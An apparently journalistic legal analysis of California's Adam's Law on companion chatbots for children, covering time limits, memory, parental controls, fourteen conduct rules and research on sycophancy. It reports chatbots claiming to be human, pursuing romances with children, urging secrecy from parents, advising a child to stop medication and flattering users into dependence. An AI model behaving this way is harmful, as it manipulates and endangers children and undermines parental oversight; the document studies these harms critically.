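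Section 27001 therefore remains enforceable for now, but Davila's reasoning would be hard to apply to chatbots. Because a chatbot composes its replies instead of sorting other people's posts as a feed does, an operator could more easily argue that limits on those replies affect speech.

The state's best argument is that SB 976 requires age checks for certain features, not for access to the service. An adult who refuses a check can still use a social network without a personalized feed. The argument also holds for a chatbot that admits children, since an adult who refuses can use the children's version. It is weaker when an operator bars children, because an adult who refuses a check may lose access entirely. The state could reply that the operator chose to bar children.

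A new legal challenge could follow once the rules are final, according to Biometric Update's *California age verification rules can't violate the constitution until they're written*. The appeals court has recently been cautious about blocking such provisions. In March 2026 it lifted an injunction against an age estimation requirement in another California law on children's online safety, Legal Newsline reported.

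If a court struck down the SB 976 standard, Adam's Law would lose its fallback for browsers. Operators could still use the age signal for apps or give every user the protections meant for children. But a company that wanted to offer adults an unrestricted chatbot on the web would have no clear way to show that it had determined their ages.

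## From break reminders to time limits and parental controls

The first two duties that Adam's Law repeals, SB 243's AI disclosure and three-hour break reminder, informed children. The signed text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), did not require the child to take the break or the operator to end the chat. A 13-year-old could dismiss the reminder at midnight and keep chatting without another reminder until 3 a.m.

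SB 243 required the operator to send the reminder only "by default" and didn't specify who could turn it off, so a company could arguably have let the minor turn it off.

Adam's Law keeps notices but relies mostly on limits that work whether or not a child reads the notices. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must cap how long a child can chat, turn off push notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

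### Notices with no fixed interval

Two new duties replace the old notices. The signed text on GovBuddy requires an operator to have a mechanism for telling a child that they are interacting with an AI system or receiving content from one. The notice must use language and a format appropriate for a child, and the operator must repeat it "periodically during extended interactions". The operator must also provide "usage reminders" and disclosures that a child is likely to notice and understand.

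The rule on language improves on SB 243, which required a "clear and conspicuous" reminder, because a message can be easy to see and still hard for a 9-year-old to understand.

The timing is looser than before because the law doesn't replace the three-hour interval with another fixed one. It doesn't define "periodically" or "extended interactions", and it gives no schedule for usage reminders. Those reminders don't have to suggest a break, so "You've been chatting for 40 minutes" might be enough. Eichen and Leong describe the new requirements as "considerably more specific" than the old ones, which is true of the time limits but not of the notices.

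One operator might repeat the AI notice every 20 minutes and another once an hour. A third could argue that a one-hour session is never "extended", so it has to repeat the notice only for children whose parents have raised the cap. A court might not accept that argument, but the wording does not rule it out.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the word "periodically" in April. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) shows that the draft made each failure to give the notice "a discrete violation". The Chamber feared that a company that guessed the wrong interval could face a separate penalty for every missed notice. Lawmakers removed the discrete-violation rule but never defined "periodically", so operators still have to guess the interval, though a wrong guess will probably lead to smaller penalties.

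### The default limits

The limits also changed before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the July analysis that reproduces TechNet's letter, describes the earlier versions.

| Setting for a child | Earlier draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Single sitting | One hour per conversation | One hour per "single continuous usage session" |
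| Whole day | Two hours | Two hours across all companion chatbots under the operator's control |
| Push notifications | Off from midnight to 6 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | Off at all times |
| Memory | Operator deletes conversations within 48 hours, unless a parent consents to memory | Off, with a looser rule at 16 and 17 |

Changing "conversation" to "session" closed a loophole. Most chatbots let users start a new conversation with one tap, so a child who reached the hour could have opened a new chat and carried on.

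The notification rule has no counterpart in SB 243. Under that law, an operator could remind a child to take a break at 7 p.m. and send a message at 7:10 inviting the child back. Committee staff pointed out that some companion apps send such messages unprompted, which extends the interaction.

### Memory, and the exception at 16

Adam's Law defines "persistent conversational memory" as a chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones. The definition excludes information that the operator needs to keep the child safe, identify the user, apply the user's preferences (including educational settings) or maintain the device's configuration. A chatbot could therefore remember that a 14-year-old wants explanations at an eighth-grade level, but by default it couldn't bring up what she said last week about a fight with a friend.

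This default addresses the concern that memory can strengthen a child's attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, advises designers that remembering personal details and shared history "can deepen emotional bonds". It recommends giving users clear ways to delete memories, reset the relationship or leave without guilt. Adam's Law takes the blunter approach of turning memory off by default. But if a parent turns it on, the new chapter gives the child no way to erase what the chatbot has kept.

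Two looser rules apply to 16- and 17-year-olds:

- An operator can store past conversations for the teenager to reopen and continue, as long as it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.
- An operator can leave memory on by default if it has effective guardrails against the risk that memory will weaken its other safety measures. It could, for example, stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier talk on topics that the operator has identified as risky for children, or use "research-backed technical controls" such as limits on long exchanges.

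The first rule makes it unclear whether younger children can continue a saved chat. If reopening one doesn't count as memory at 16, it might count at 15, in which case a ninth grader returning to yesterday's history essay would have to start again. But the ordinary definition of memory may never have covered this, because continuing a chat isn't obviously using it in a *future* conversation.

The second rule is a large concession, because an operator with good enough guardrails doesn't have to turn memory off for older teenagers. Adam Raine was 16, so the looser rule would have applied to him. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the bill's passage, accurately refers to "limitations" on memory.

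OpenAI had argued for something like this. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter urging Newsom to sign, it called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers because it helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns and apply safeguards consistently. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, added that memory lets teenagers continue long learning projects without starting over.

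Safety is a weak reason for leaving memory on, because the definition already exempts information that the operator needs to protect a child of any age. Learning is a stronger reason, but it applies equally to a 15-year-old, who doesn't benefit from the exception.

### What parents can change

Several companies already offered controls like these. According to the July analysis, OpenAI had announced that parents could link to a teenager's account and turn off memory and chat history, and Meta had introduced daily time limits for its chatbots. An optional control normally helps a child only if a parent finds and uses it. Under Adam's Law, the limits are on by default, and a parent has to act to loosen them.

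Parental controls must let a parent adjust every default. A parent can turn memory on, allow notifications, or change the one-hour and two-hour caps, for which the law sets no maximum or minimum. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay as they are. Read literally, this rule also stops a 17-year-old from setting a stricter limit for herself, although an operator could presumably offer that as a separate feature.

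Controls must also let parents shut off access completely for a child under 16. Operators don't have to offer this option to parents of 16- and 17-year-olds, but those parents can still adjust the daily cap, and setting it to zero minutes would have the same effect if the operator allowed it.

The new chapter doesn't specify how an operator should check that the person on the linked account is really a parent. A teenager could try to use a second email address to pose as a parent and remove every limit. An operator that made this easy would have trouble defending its controls.

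The definition of "parent" excludes the parents of an emancipated minor, a person under 18 whom the law treats as independent. But an emancipated minor is still a "child" under Adam's Law, so no one would have the power to change the defaults. An emancipated 17-year-old would be subject to the two-hour cap until turning 18.

Operators must "actively promote" parental controls through methods such as reminders, updates and tutorials. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, they must also test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. An earlier draft required the test every year.

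The duty to promote parental controls could work against the time limits. A company that earns more when children chat longer has a reason to remind parents that they can raise the limit, and a message explaining how would count as promoting the controls. The law bans "dark patterns" (designs that substantially impair a user's choice) in the interface for these features, but an honest reminder about raising the limit wouldn't be one.

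### One afternoon under each law

Suppose a 14-year-old wants to chat with one chatbot from 4 p.m. to 8:30 p.m. The operator knows her age, no parent has linked an account, and the operator treats a 15-minute pause as the end of a session.

| Time | Under SB 243 | Under Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 p.m. | She learns that she is talking to AI | She gets an AI notice in language suited to a child |
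| 4:00 to 5:00 | No reminder is due | Repeat notices and usage reminders, at times the operator chooses |
| 5:00 | She keeps chatting | The session cap stops her |
| 5:15 | She keeps chatting | She starts a second session |
| 6:15 | She keeps chatting | She reaches the two-hour daily cap and can't continue |
| 7:00 | The operator must have reminded her to take a break by now | Still locked out |
| 8:30 | She stops, after four and a half hours and one required reminder | Still locked out |

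SB 243 would have required the next reminder by 10 p.m., long after she had stopped.

The result changes if she has more than one app, because the daily cap covers only chatbots "under the operator's control" and operators don't have to share how long a child has been chatting. She could use one company's chatbot from 4 to 5, a second company's from 5 to 6, and then go back to each for another hour. By 8 p.m. she would have used up both allowances without a break, and she could then use a third app until 8:30 with every company still obeying the law.

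A linked parent can also change the result. If her father raises both caps to five hours, she can chat straight through with the first chatbot. The operator must still give her notices and usage reminders, but it no longer has to send one by 7 p.m. For children whose parents lift the limits, the old law made the timing of reminders more certain.

### What counts as a session

The 15-minute pause in the example is an assumption. Adam's Law doesn't define a "single continuous usage session" or set a minimum gap between sessions. An operator could let a child back in after 30 seconds, which would make the hourly cap little more than a reminder to click through, though the daily cap would still apply. SB 243 also didn't specify how long a pause would restart the three-hour clock on "continuing" interactions.

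The session cap also refers to time with "a companion chatbot", in the singular. On a platform with thousands of characters, it is unclear whether a child who switches characters starts a new session. If each character counts as a separate chatbot, the child might be able to use the full two hours without a pause.

The effect of the daily cap depends on when a day starts. If it starts at midnight, a child could chat from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. with one short break in each two-hour block, using two days' allowances in one night. A rolling 24-hour period would prevent this, but the law doesn't require one. It is also unclear whether an open app counts as chatting after the child puts the phone down.

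The time limits have no exception for a child who reaches one during an emotional crisis. The separate crisis protocol still applies, so an operator would be wise to make sure its time-limit screen doesn't cut off a hotline referral.

The new chapter doesn't direct the Attorney General to write rules on any of these points. Operators will have to decide for themselves, and a court may later disagree.

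### Evidence on reminders and limits

An AI notice is most useful to a child who has been misled about what they are talking to. The July analysis summarizes a letter from 42 state attorneys general in which parents reported that chatbots talking with children claimed to be real humans and to feel abandoned.

Many users form attachments to chatbots without mistaking them for people. Committee staff quoted a 2026 paper by Fraser and colleagues, which found that users are often fully aware, when they stop to think, that the system is not a person, but still find the interaction meaningful. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) similarly describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it.

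Users can become strongly attached to AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews an interview study of 14 Replika users, who talked to the chatbot daily for minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked. In another study, Replika users rated how close they felt to their AI companion and to various people in their lives, and they felt closer to the companion than to anyone except a family member. These users probably didn't need a notice to tell them that Replika was AI.

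Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that notices may even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as calling it "a mistake to assume that mandated reminders will significantly reduce risks" for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to. The two researchers worry most about isolated users, who may feel worse when a message reminds them that their only confidant isn't real. They expect less risk in less emotionally intense conversations, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

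Their paper makes an argument without running a trial, and it doesn't measure how often reminders cause distress. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. If they are right that wording and timing matter, the vague word "periodically" has an advantage over a fixed interval, because an operator can adjust its notices as the evidence improves. The same vagueness also lets an operator choose whatever schedule interrupts children least.

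A chatbot's behavior may matter more than the notices users see. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with users. The relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, including participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended, even though the chatbot's appeal declined over the four weeks. The researchers cautioned that growing attachment isn't necessarily harmful, since attachment also deepens in healthy human relationships.

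A randomized study gives some reason to doubt that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some participants to a chatbot and others to word games, then followed up four weeks after the study ended. Of the 65 chatbot users who answered, 14 (22%) had kept using the chatbot after the study, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%) who had kept playing. Only six of the chatbot users said they were still using it at the follow-up.

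These participants didn't choose the chatbot, so they may have little in common with a lonely teenager who did. The average can also be low even if a few people use the chatbot very heavily, and a time limit affects those users most. According to the July analysis, which cites a 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, 11% of teenagers use companion chatbots daily. Many of them probably chat for less than two hours.

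The study also compared a chatbot with word games, so it can't show what happens when a chatbot locks a child out after an hour. A cap will almost certainly reduce the time a child spends with one company's chatbot, because it works without the child having to agree with it or read a message. It is much harder to predict whether the child will then call a friend, go to sleep or open another chatbot, and the case for the caps depends heavily on which of these happens.

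### One limit for every kind of chatbot

TechNet opposed fixed defaults for every product as "one-size-fits-all" because the definition can cover general-purpose assistants. It also saw a contradiction in the bill, which requires operators to assess their own products' risks but prescribes the same time limits whatever they find.

Some evidence supports treating the products differently. When researchers asked ChatGPT users the same question about closeness that they had asked Replika users, the ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That figure is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't show how many of those teenagers also use ChatGPT for companionship.

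If ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, the caps would count an hour of algebra the same as an hour of talking about a breakup. A student who used it for two hours on a research project after school couldn't ask it a chemistry question that evening unless a parent had raised the cap.

Supporters of the bill replied that strict defaults spare parents a job they can't do well. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, wrote that parents "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control". When Newsom announced the new laws, he told reporters that "parents can't compete" with the engineering and the algorithms, Lecher reported. Parents can also adjust every default, so a family that finds two hours too short for homework can extend the limit.

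That answer works only for a teenager with an involved parent. If a student's parents don't use the app, don't read English well or never respond to the request to link accounts, the student is still limited to two hours for school work, while a classmate's parent can allow unlimited time on a companion app.

Lawmakers seem to have accepted TechNet's objection only in part. They loosened the memory rule for older teenagers and protected educational preferences, but they made the notification rule stricter and kept both time limits. OpenAI supported the bill anyway. Its letter lists seven requirements it supports, including tools for parents to limit their children's use, but not the one-hour and two-hour caps. The letter adds that further study during implementation "will provide opportunities to improve key provisions".

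## What a chatbot may say to a child

SB 243 had a crisis protocol for users of any age, but its only content rule for known minors dealt with sexual material. From 1 July 2027, Section 21812(d)(5) of Adam's Law replaces that rule with fourteen conduct rules. Two cover sexual material, and the rest cover topics from medical advice to flattery.

Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from breaking these rules, but they don't have to guarantee that it never will. SB 243 used the same standard for sexual material.

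### Two ways to define sexual material

SB 243 required operators to guard against a chatbot making "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" for a minor, or "directly stating" that the minor ought to take part in such conduct. The definition comes from federal criminal law, in the U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter*, which lists real or simulated intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and lascivious exhibition of the genitals, anus or pubic area. The test is mostly factual, because anyone can usually tell whether a picture shows people having sex, and its artistic merit makes no difference.

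Adam's Law uses "obscene matter" and "sexual abuse material" instead. A chatbot should not engage in either with a child, or depict the child or anyone else engaging in it. The test for obscenity is in Section 311 of California's Penal Code, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces. Material is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it meets three conditions:

1. It appeals to the prurient interest (roughly, a shameful or morbid interest in sex), as the average person would judge it by current statewide standards.
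2. It depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
3. It lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The meaning of "sexual abuse material" is less certain, because the new chapter defines only "*child* sexual abuse material", a phrase the conduct rules don't use. The drafters almost certainly meant the same thing by both. The chapter's definition, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), covers child pornography under federal law and obscene matter that depicts a minor in sexual conduct.

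The federal list therefore still matters for pictures of minors. The federal definition of child pornography includes an image altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the image is obscene. A realistic fake of a classmate in a sexual pose would count under both laws. But the federal definition of computer-generated images that look like a real minor excludes drawings and cartoons, so the new rules cover a picture of an anime-style character only if it is obscene.

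Adam's Law also mentions "a sexual deepfake" without defining the term. Because the word "including" comes before it, a court could read the law as forbidding every sexual deepfake or only obscene ones. Under the narrower reading, the ban would not cover explicit but non-obscene pictures that students made of their teacher.

### What the new definitions miss

Suppose a 15-year-old asks for a realistic picture of two adults having sex, and the chatbot makes one that is explicit but not legally obscene. A lot of material in this category is legal to sell to adults. SB 243 required reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from making such pictures for minors, but the sexual rules in Adam's Law don't.

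California already had a test for minors that the drafters could have borrowed. Penal Code section 313 defines "harmful matter" in nearly the same words as obscene matter, except that the material must lack serious value "for minors". A sexually explicit artwork might have serious value for adults and none for a 10-year-old.

Suppose a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that she is ready to have sex with her boyfriend and should do it. SB 243 covered this as a direct statement. Under Adam's Law, the advice is unlikely to be obscene because it barely describes sex, and the rule against encouraging dangerous behavior doesn't mention sex. No conduct rule clearly forbids the advice, though an operator might still have to address it through its risk assessment.

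The new wording covers more written material. SB 243's rule covered pictures and direct statements, so a chatbot could write an explicit scene with a 13-year-old user as long as it didn't tell the child to do anything. The new wording uses the Penal Code's term "matter", which includes writing, so it also covers obscene stories.

| What the chatbot does with a child | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
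| Makes an explicit picture of adults that isn't obscene | Covered | Not covered by the sexual rules |
| Writes an obscene story that doesn't urge the child to do anything | Not covered | Covered |
| Advises a 14-year-old to have sex with her boyfriend | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Plays a devoted boyfriend, with no sexual content | Not covered | Covered by the rule on romance |

The obscenity test is also awkward to apply to a chat. A court has to judge material "as a whole", but the whole could be one message, one session or six months of conversation that was mostly about homework. An operator's filter, however, has to screen each reply as the chatbot produces it.

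The Legislature probably chose the term "obscene matter" because it is constitutionally safe. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Miller v. California* (1973) that the First Amendment does not protect obscene material, and the California Supreme Court rejected a claim in 1976 that Section 311 was too vague. The test also leaves room for sex education, which has scientific value. These are good reasons to use the term, but they don't explain why the Legislature dropped SB 243's rule on urging a minor toward sex, an omission that looks more like an oversight.

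### Simulated romance

Adam's Law also bars a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", which fills part of this gap. A chatbot that plays a 16-year-old's girlfriend breaks the rule even if the conversation never becomes sexual. If the chatbot urges the teenager to have sex with the girlfriend character, the operator can't defend itself by arguing that the words weren't obscene.

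Legislators had several reports of this behavior. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), lists more of the parents' complaints from the letter by state attorneys general. In one, a chatbot with the persona of a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for a sexual encounter. In others, chatbots with adult personas pursued romances with children and told them to hide the relationships from their parents. *State Senate Advances Legislation Strengthening California's Landmark Protections for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, adds that leaked documents showed Meta's standards had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors.

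The rule covers romantic interest in *the child*, so a chatbot can still help a student write a love story or explain *Romeo and Juliet*. Role-play is harder to classify. If a 15-year-old invents a knight and asks the chatbot to play the princess who loves him, the chatbot is arguably simulating interest in the knight. But the child is speaking as the knight, so a cautious operator would probably have the chatbot refuse.

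The July analysis doesn't include the ban on romance in its list of conduct rules. The teachers' union CFT then wanted a ban on simulated affection and friendship as well. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, which would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it, wanted it to borrow from a chatbot bill recently passed in New York. Committee staff suggested aligning the two bills to "clearly prohibit simulated intimacy, affection or friendship". The final text names only romance, so a chatbot can still present itself as a child's friend, within the limits of the other rules.

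### The stricter wording in SB 300

SB 300 would have covered both the explicit picture and the advice to the 14-year-old. It kept the federal definition and the ban on direct statements, but removed the word "visual", so written material would count too. It also added "facilitating the exchange of" sexually explicit material. That phrase, which the text on GovBuddy doesn't define, might have covered a chatbot that helped a teenager send someone an explicit photo.

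The bill also replaced "institute reasonable measures to prevent" with "prevent". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that this would have made operators liable for explicit content "regardless of the measures they take". In the press release from Padilla's office, an official at the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported SB 300, said reasonable efforts were not "good enough".

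The trade groups that opposed SB 300 called the result "a de facto strict liability regime", because it would treat a company with extensive safeguards the same as one with none. This is a fair objection to the word "prevent", since language models' output isn't fully predictable, but it doesn't apply to covering more kinds of sexual material. The Legislature could have avoided the gaps in the final law by combining SB 300's wider scope with SB 243's requirement of reasonable measures.

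### All fourteen rules

The list of rules grew late in the session. The table gives the rules in the order they appear in the signed text on GovBuddy and compares each with the committee's summary of the June draft.

| What operators must try to stop a chatbot from doing with a child | In the committee's July summary |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or serious harm to others | Yes |
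| Trying to diagnose or treat a health condition | Yes |
| Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material | Yes |
| Depicting anyone engaging in such material | Yes |
| Discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult | Yes |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often | Yes |
| Claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human | Yes, without "capable of emotion" |
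| Asking for gifts or spending to keep the relationship going | Yes, in more general terms |
| Running ads in the chat that break the law's advertising limits | Yes, as a ban on product ads |
| Expressing or simulating romantic interest | No |
| Claiming to understand the child through a special relationship | No |
| Encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support | No |
| Using excessive praise or flattery | As a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies |
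| Encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide use of the chatbot | No |

Most of the late additions concern the child's relationship with the chatbot. Senator Steve Padilla's office described the rules on harmful output as building on the vetoed AB 1064. AB 1064's restrictions depended on what a chatbot was capable of, while Adam's Law lets the operator offer the chatbot and judges the operator by what it did to prevent such output.

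### Dangerous acts and medical advice

The rule on dangerous acts covers encouragement but not information, so a chatbot can tell a student writing a report what opioids do. The rule's list of dangers is fairly short. It includes physical harm and severe emotional harm to others, but it doesn't mention gambling, vaping or risky stunts.

The medical rule exempts a chatbot made for diagnosis or treatment, but only if the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device and federal health privacy law applies to it. Few general-purpose assistants could qualify.

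In one case in the attorneys general's letter, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and how to hide this from their parents. Under Adam's Law, that advice would probably count as an attempt to treat the child. The rule on secrecy wouldn't obviously apply, because it covers hiding use of the chatbot, not hiding a decision to stop medication.

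The California Chamber of Commerce complained in April that the words "diagnose or treat" didn't separate harmful conduct from "general wellness suggestions", but lawmakers kept the wording. Suggesting that a 13-year-old with a headache drink water and lie down is arguably treatment, though it's hard to imagine a prosecutor pursuing it. An operator could respond by making its chatbot refuse every health question, which would leave children with less help than a search engine gives.

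The rule against discouraging a child from seeking help is easier to defend. The July analysis repeats allegations that ChatGPT discouraged Adam Raine from turning to his family and encouraged him to drink alcohol. The law now lists both kinds of conduct.

The Chamber also worried that the rule on breaks could apply to a chatbot that was only keeping a conversation going. The signed text covers discouraging breaks and suggesting that the child "needs to return frequently". A follow-up question about a child's essay does neither. A language tutor that recommends ten minutes of practice every day comes closer to violating the rule, even though daily practice is good advice.

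### Claims about feelings and friendship

SB 243 required a notice that a chatbot was artificial, but its text did not directly stop the chatbot from contradicting that notice afterward. Adam's Law bars a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion.

Taken literally, the last of these could cover polite phrases like "I'm happy to help," though few children would take that as a claim about the chatbot's inner life. "I felt so lonely while you were at school" is a much clearer violation. The rule also has no exception for fiction, so it's unclear whether a chatbot playing a human detective in a mystery game is "claiming" to be human.

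Two rules deal with attachment. A chatbot shouldn't claim to understand the child because of a special relationship, as in "nobody knows you the way I do". It also shouldn't encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. It can still respond kindly to an upset child, but telling her to come to it first whenever she feels sad would probably break the second rule.

These rules are in some tension with the products they regulate. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on its ability to meet social needs, and committee staff quoted research that lists emotional support and comfort among the benefits users report. The law lets operators offer children such a chatbot, but the chatbot may not promote one of the main reasons people use it. That may be the right compromise if the danger is dependence, but operators will have to distinguish giving support from encouraging reliance,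 often within a single reply.

The rule on spending is narrower and applies only when a chatbot presents a gift or purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. An operator can still sell ordinary subscriptions, but its chatbot shouldn't tell a 12-year-old that the friendship will end unless she buys it a virtual necklace.

The secrecy rule matches the attorneys general's advice to stop chatbots from encouraging children to keep secrets from parents. The rule also protects the time limits and other default settings, since a chatbot could otherwise show a child how to remove them.

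### The exception for abuse and bullying

None of the fourteen rules prevents a chatbot from giving a child "age-appropriate information or resources" about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances. Without this exception, an operator might block any conversation in which a child described sexual abuse, for fear of breaking the rules on sexual content. It might also hesitate to let a chatbot discuss a parent's violence.

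The exception covers information and resources, so it doesn't excuse flattery or romance in a conversation about bullying. Its effect on the secrecy rule is less clear. If a child says her father hits her and reads her messages, a domestic violence counselor might explain how to hide a search for help. A chatbot that did the same would be encouraging her to conceal her use of it, but it would also be giving her information about staying safe. The exception should cover this case, because a child in danger from a parent is among those most likely to need it.

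### How "sycophantic" became "excessive praise"

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate what they do. The tendency comes partly from training, because people who rate a model's answers often prefer the ones that agree with them.

The June draft defined a reply as "sycophantic" if it endorsed what a user liked or wanted and its main aim or result was to keep the user engaged. A reply was "excessively sycophantic" if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The second test comes from California privacy law's definition of a dark pattern.

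The industry coalition led by the Chamber called the term pejorative and its definition subjective, and asked lawmakers to ban "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. The American Innovators Network argued that startups couldn't comply with such a vague rule. Committee staff suggested that the bill's author clarify the wording.

The signed law bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is easier to apply in one respect, because a reader can compare the praise with what the child did, and nobody has to prove why the chatbot flattered the child or how it affected the child's choices. For example, it is disproportionate to call a routine algebra answer the work of a once-in-a-generation genius, but not to say "well done".

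But the new wording seems to leave out agreement. Suppose a 15-year-old describes cutting off a friend over a small argument and asks whether she was right. The chatbot replies, "You did what you needed to do." It has validated her without praising her much. The draft might have covered this reply if it was part of a pattern that kept her engaged and distorted her judgment, but the final text probably doesn't.

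### The evidence on sycophancy

The best evidence that this matters comes from a paper in *Science* that the July analysis also cites. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Another model classified the replies. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

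- **3,027 open-ended requests for advice.** The models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than that of people, who endorsed the action 39% of the time.
- **2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.** The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases.
- **6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception and forgery.** The models endorsed 47%.

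In the paper, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The July analysis applies this figure to "deceptive, harmful, or illegal behavior", but it comes from requests for personal advice in general.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

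| Effect of the sycophantic reply | First imagined-dilemma experiment | Second imagined-dilemma experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | Up 62% | Up 43% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Down 28% | Down 21% | Down 10% |

The live chat is closest to real use and had the smallest effects. They were still notable for one conversation, at about one point on a seven-point scale for being in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

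Participants also liked the sycophantic replies more. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chat and one of the other experiments, were 13% more likely to want to use the same model again. An operator that removes sycophancy could therefore lose users to one that doesn't, which is a good argument for a rule that applies to both.

Telling the study's participants that a reply came from AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgment. This supports California's move from notices alone, as in SB 243, to rules about the chatbot's conduct. The researchers also compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral one and found no significant difference in the effect on people's judgments. The effect depended on whether the reply endorsed the user. A company could comply with the flattery rule by making its chatbot sound more restrained while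 still telling children they were right.

The study has limits as evidence about children. Its participants lived in the United States and averaged 38 years old. It measured what they intended to do after a single exchange, not what happened to their relationships. It also had no neutral condition, so the criticism, rather than the endorsement, could explain some of the gap between the groups. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, and current chatbots may behave differently. Still, Cheng and colleagues found the effect across many kinds of participants, so teenagers are unlikely to be immune to it.

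The July analysis quotes another group of researchers, who argue that this effect could develop into a long-term loop. A chatbot would reinforce a vulnerable user's mistaken belief, the user would then steer the chatbot toward more of the same, and the two would form an "echo chamber of one". The experiments in *Science* didn't follow anyone long enough to test this.

### Are these rules constitutional?

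The American Innovators Network complained that the sycophancy rule was vague, which would make it hard for a company to know what to do and could lead it to suppress lawful speech to be safe. The final wording helps somewhat, but a court could still ask how much praise is disproportionate to a 9-year-old's first poem. The rules on sexual content are much less open to this complaint because courts have applied the obscenity test for decades.

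Committee staff began their lengthy answer to the First Amendment objection with legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that AI has no more right to free speech than a toaster does, although restricting its output might violate people's rights. The question then is whether a chatbot's words express anyone's views. Programmers write the rules of traditional software, but a language model learns patterns from data and generates text that nobody chose in advance.

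The staff found some support in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. The majority generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices even when algorithms carry them out. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection may weaken as an AI system acts with less human direction. The staff concluded, in Sunstein's words, that an AI operating on its own "can be stopped, consistent with the First Amendment".

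Companies do shape what their chatbots say, which helps them argue that the output is their own expression. They choose the personality, write instructions and train the model toward the answers they want. The staff acknowledged this, quoting scholars who argue that output may carry people's own ideas when a small group has "meticulously" crafted it. Supporters of the bill slightly strengthened the companies' argument by calling sycophancy a "curated design choice", although a deliberate choice also makes it easier to treat flattery as a product defect.

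The staff accepted that children have a right to information, but doubted that courts would extend that right to text a machine generates to keep children engaged. That description fits a companion app better than a general assistant explaining the causes of the First World War.

The staff also argued that the bill applied to "abhorrent content" that a human adult would probably be liable for saying to a child. This reasonably describes the rules on sexual material and encouraging self-harm, but it doesn't fit flattery. It also fits the final list less well than the draft, because lawmakers later added rules on special relationships and emotional support. An adult can legally tell a teenager "you can always lean on me". To defend those rules, the state would need to rely more on the argument that a chatbot's words are not human speech, or on the particular effects of such words when a machine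 produces them for millions of children.

Courts have said little so far about what a chatbot may say to a child. In May 2025, a judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had formed a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots. The ruling let the case go forward on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

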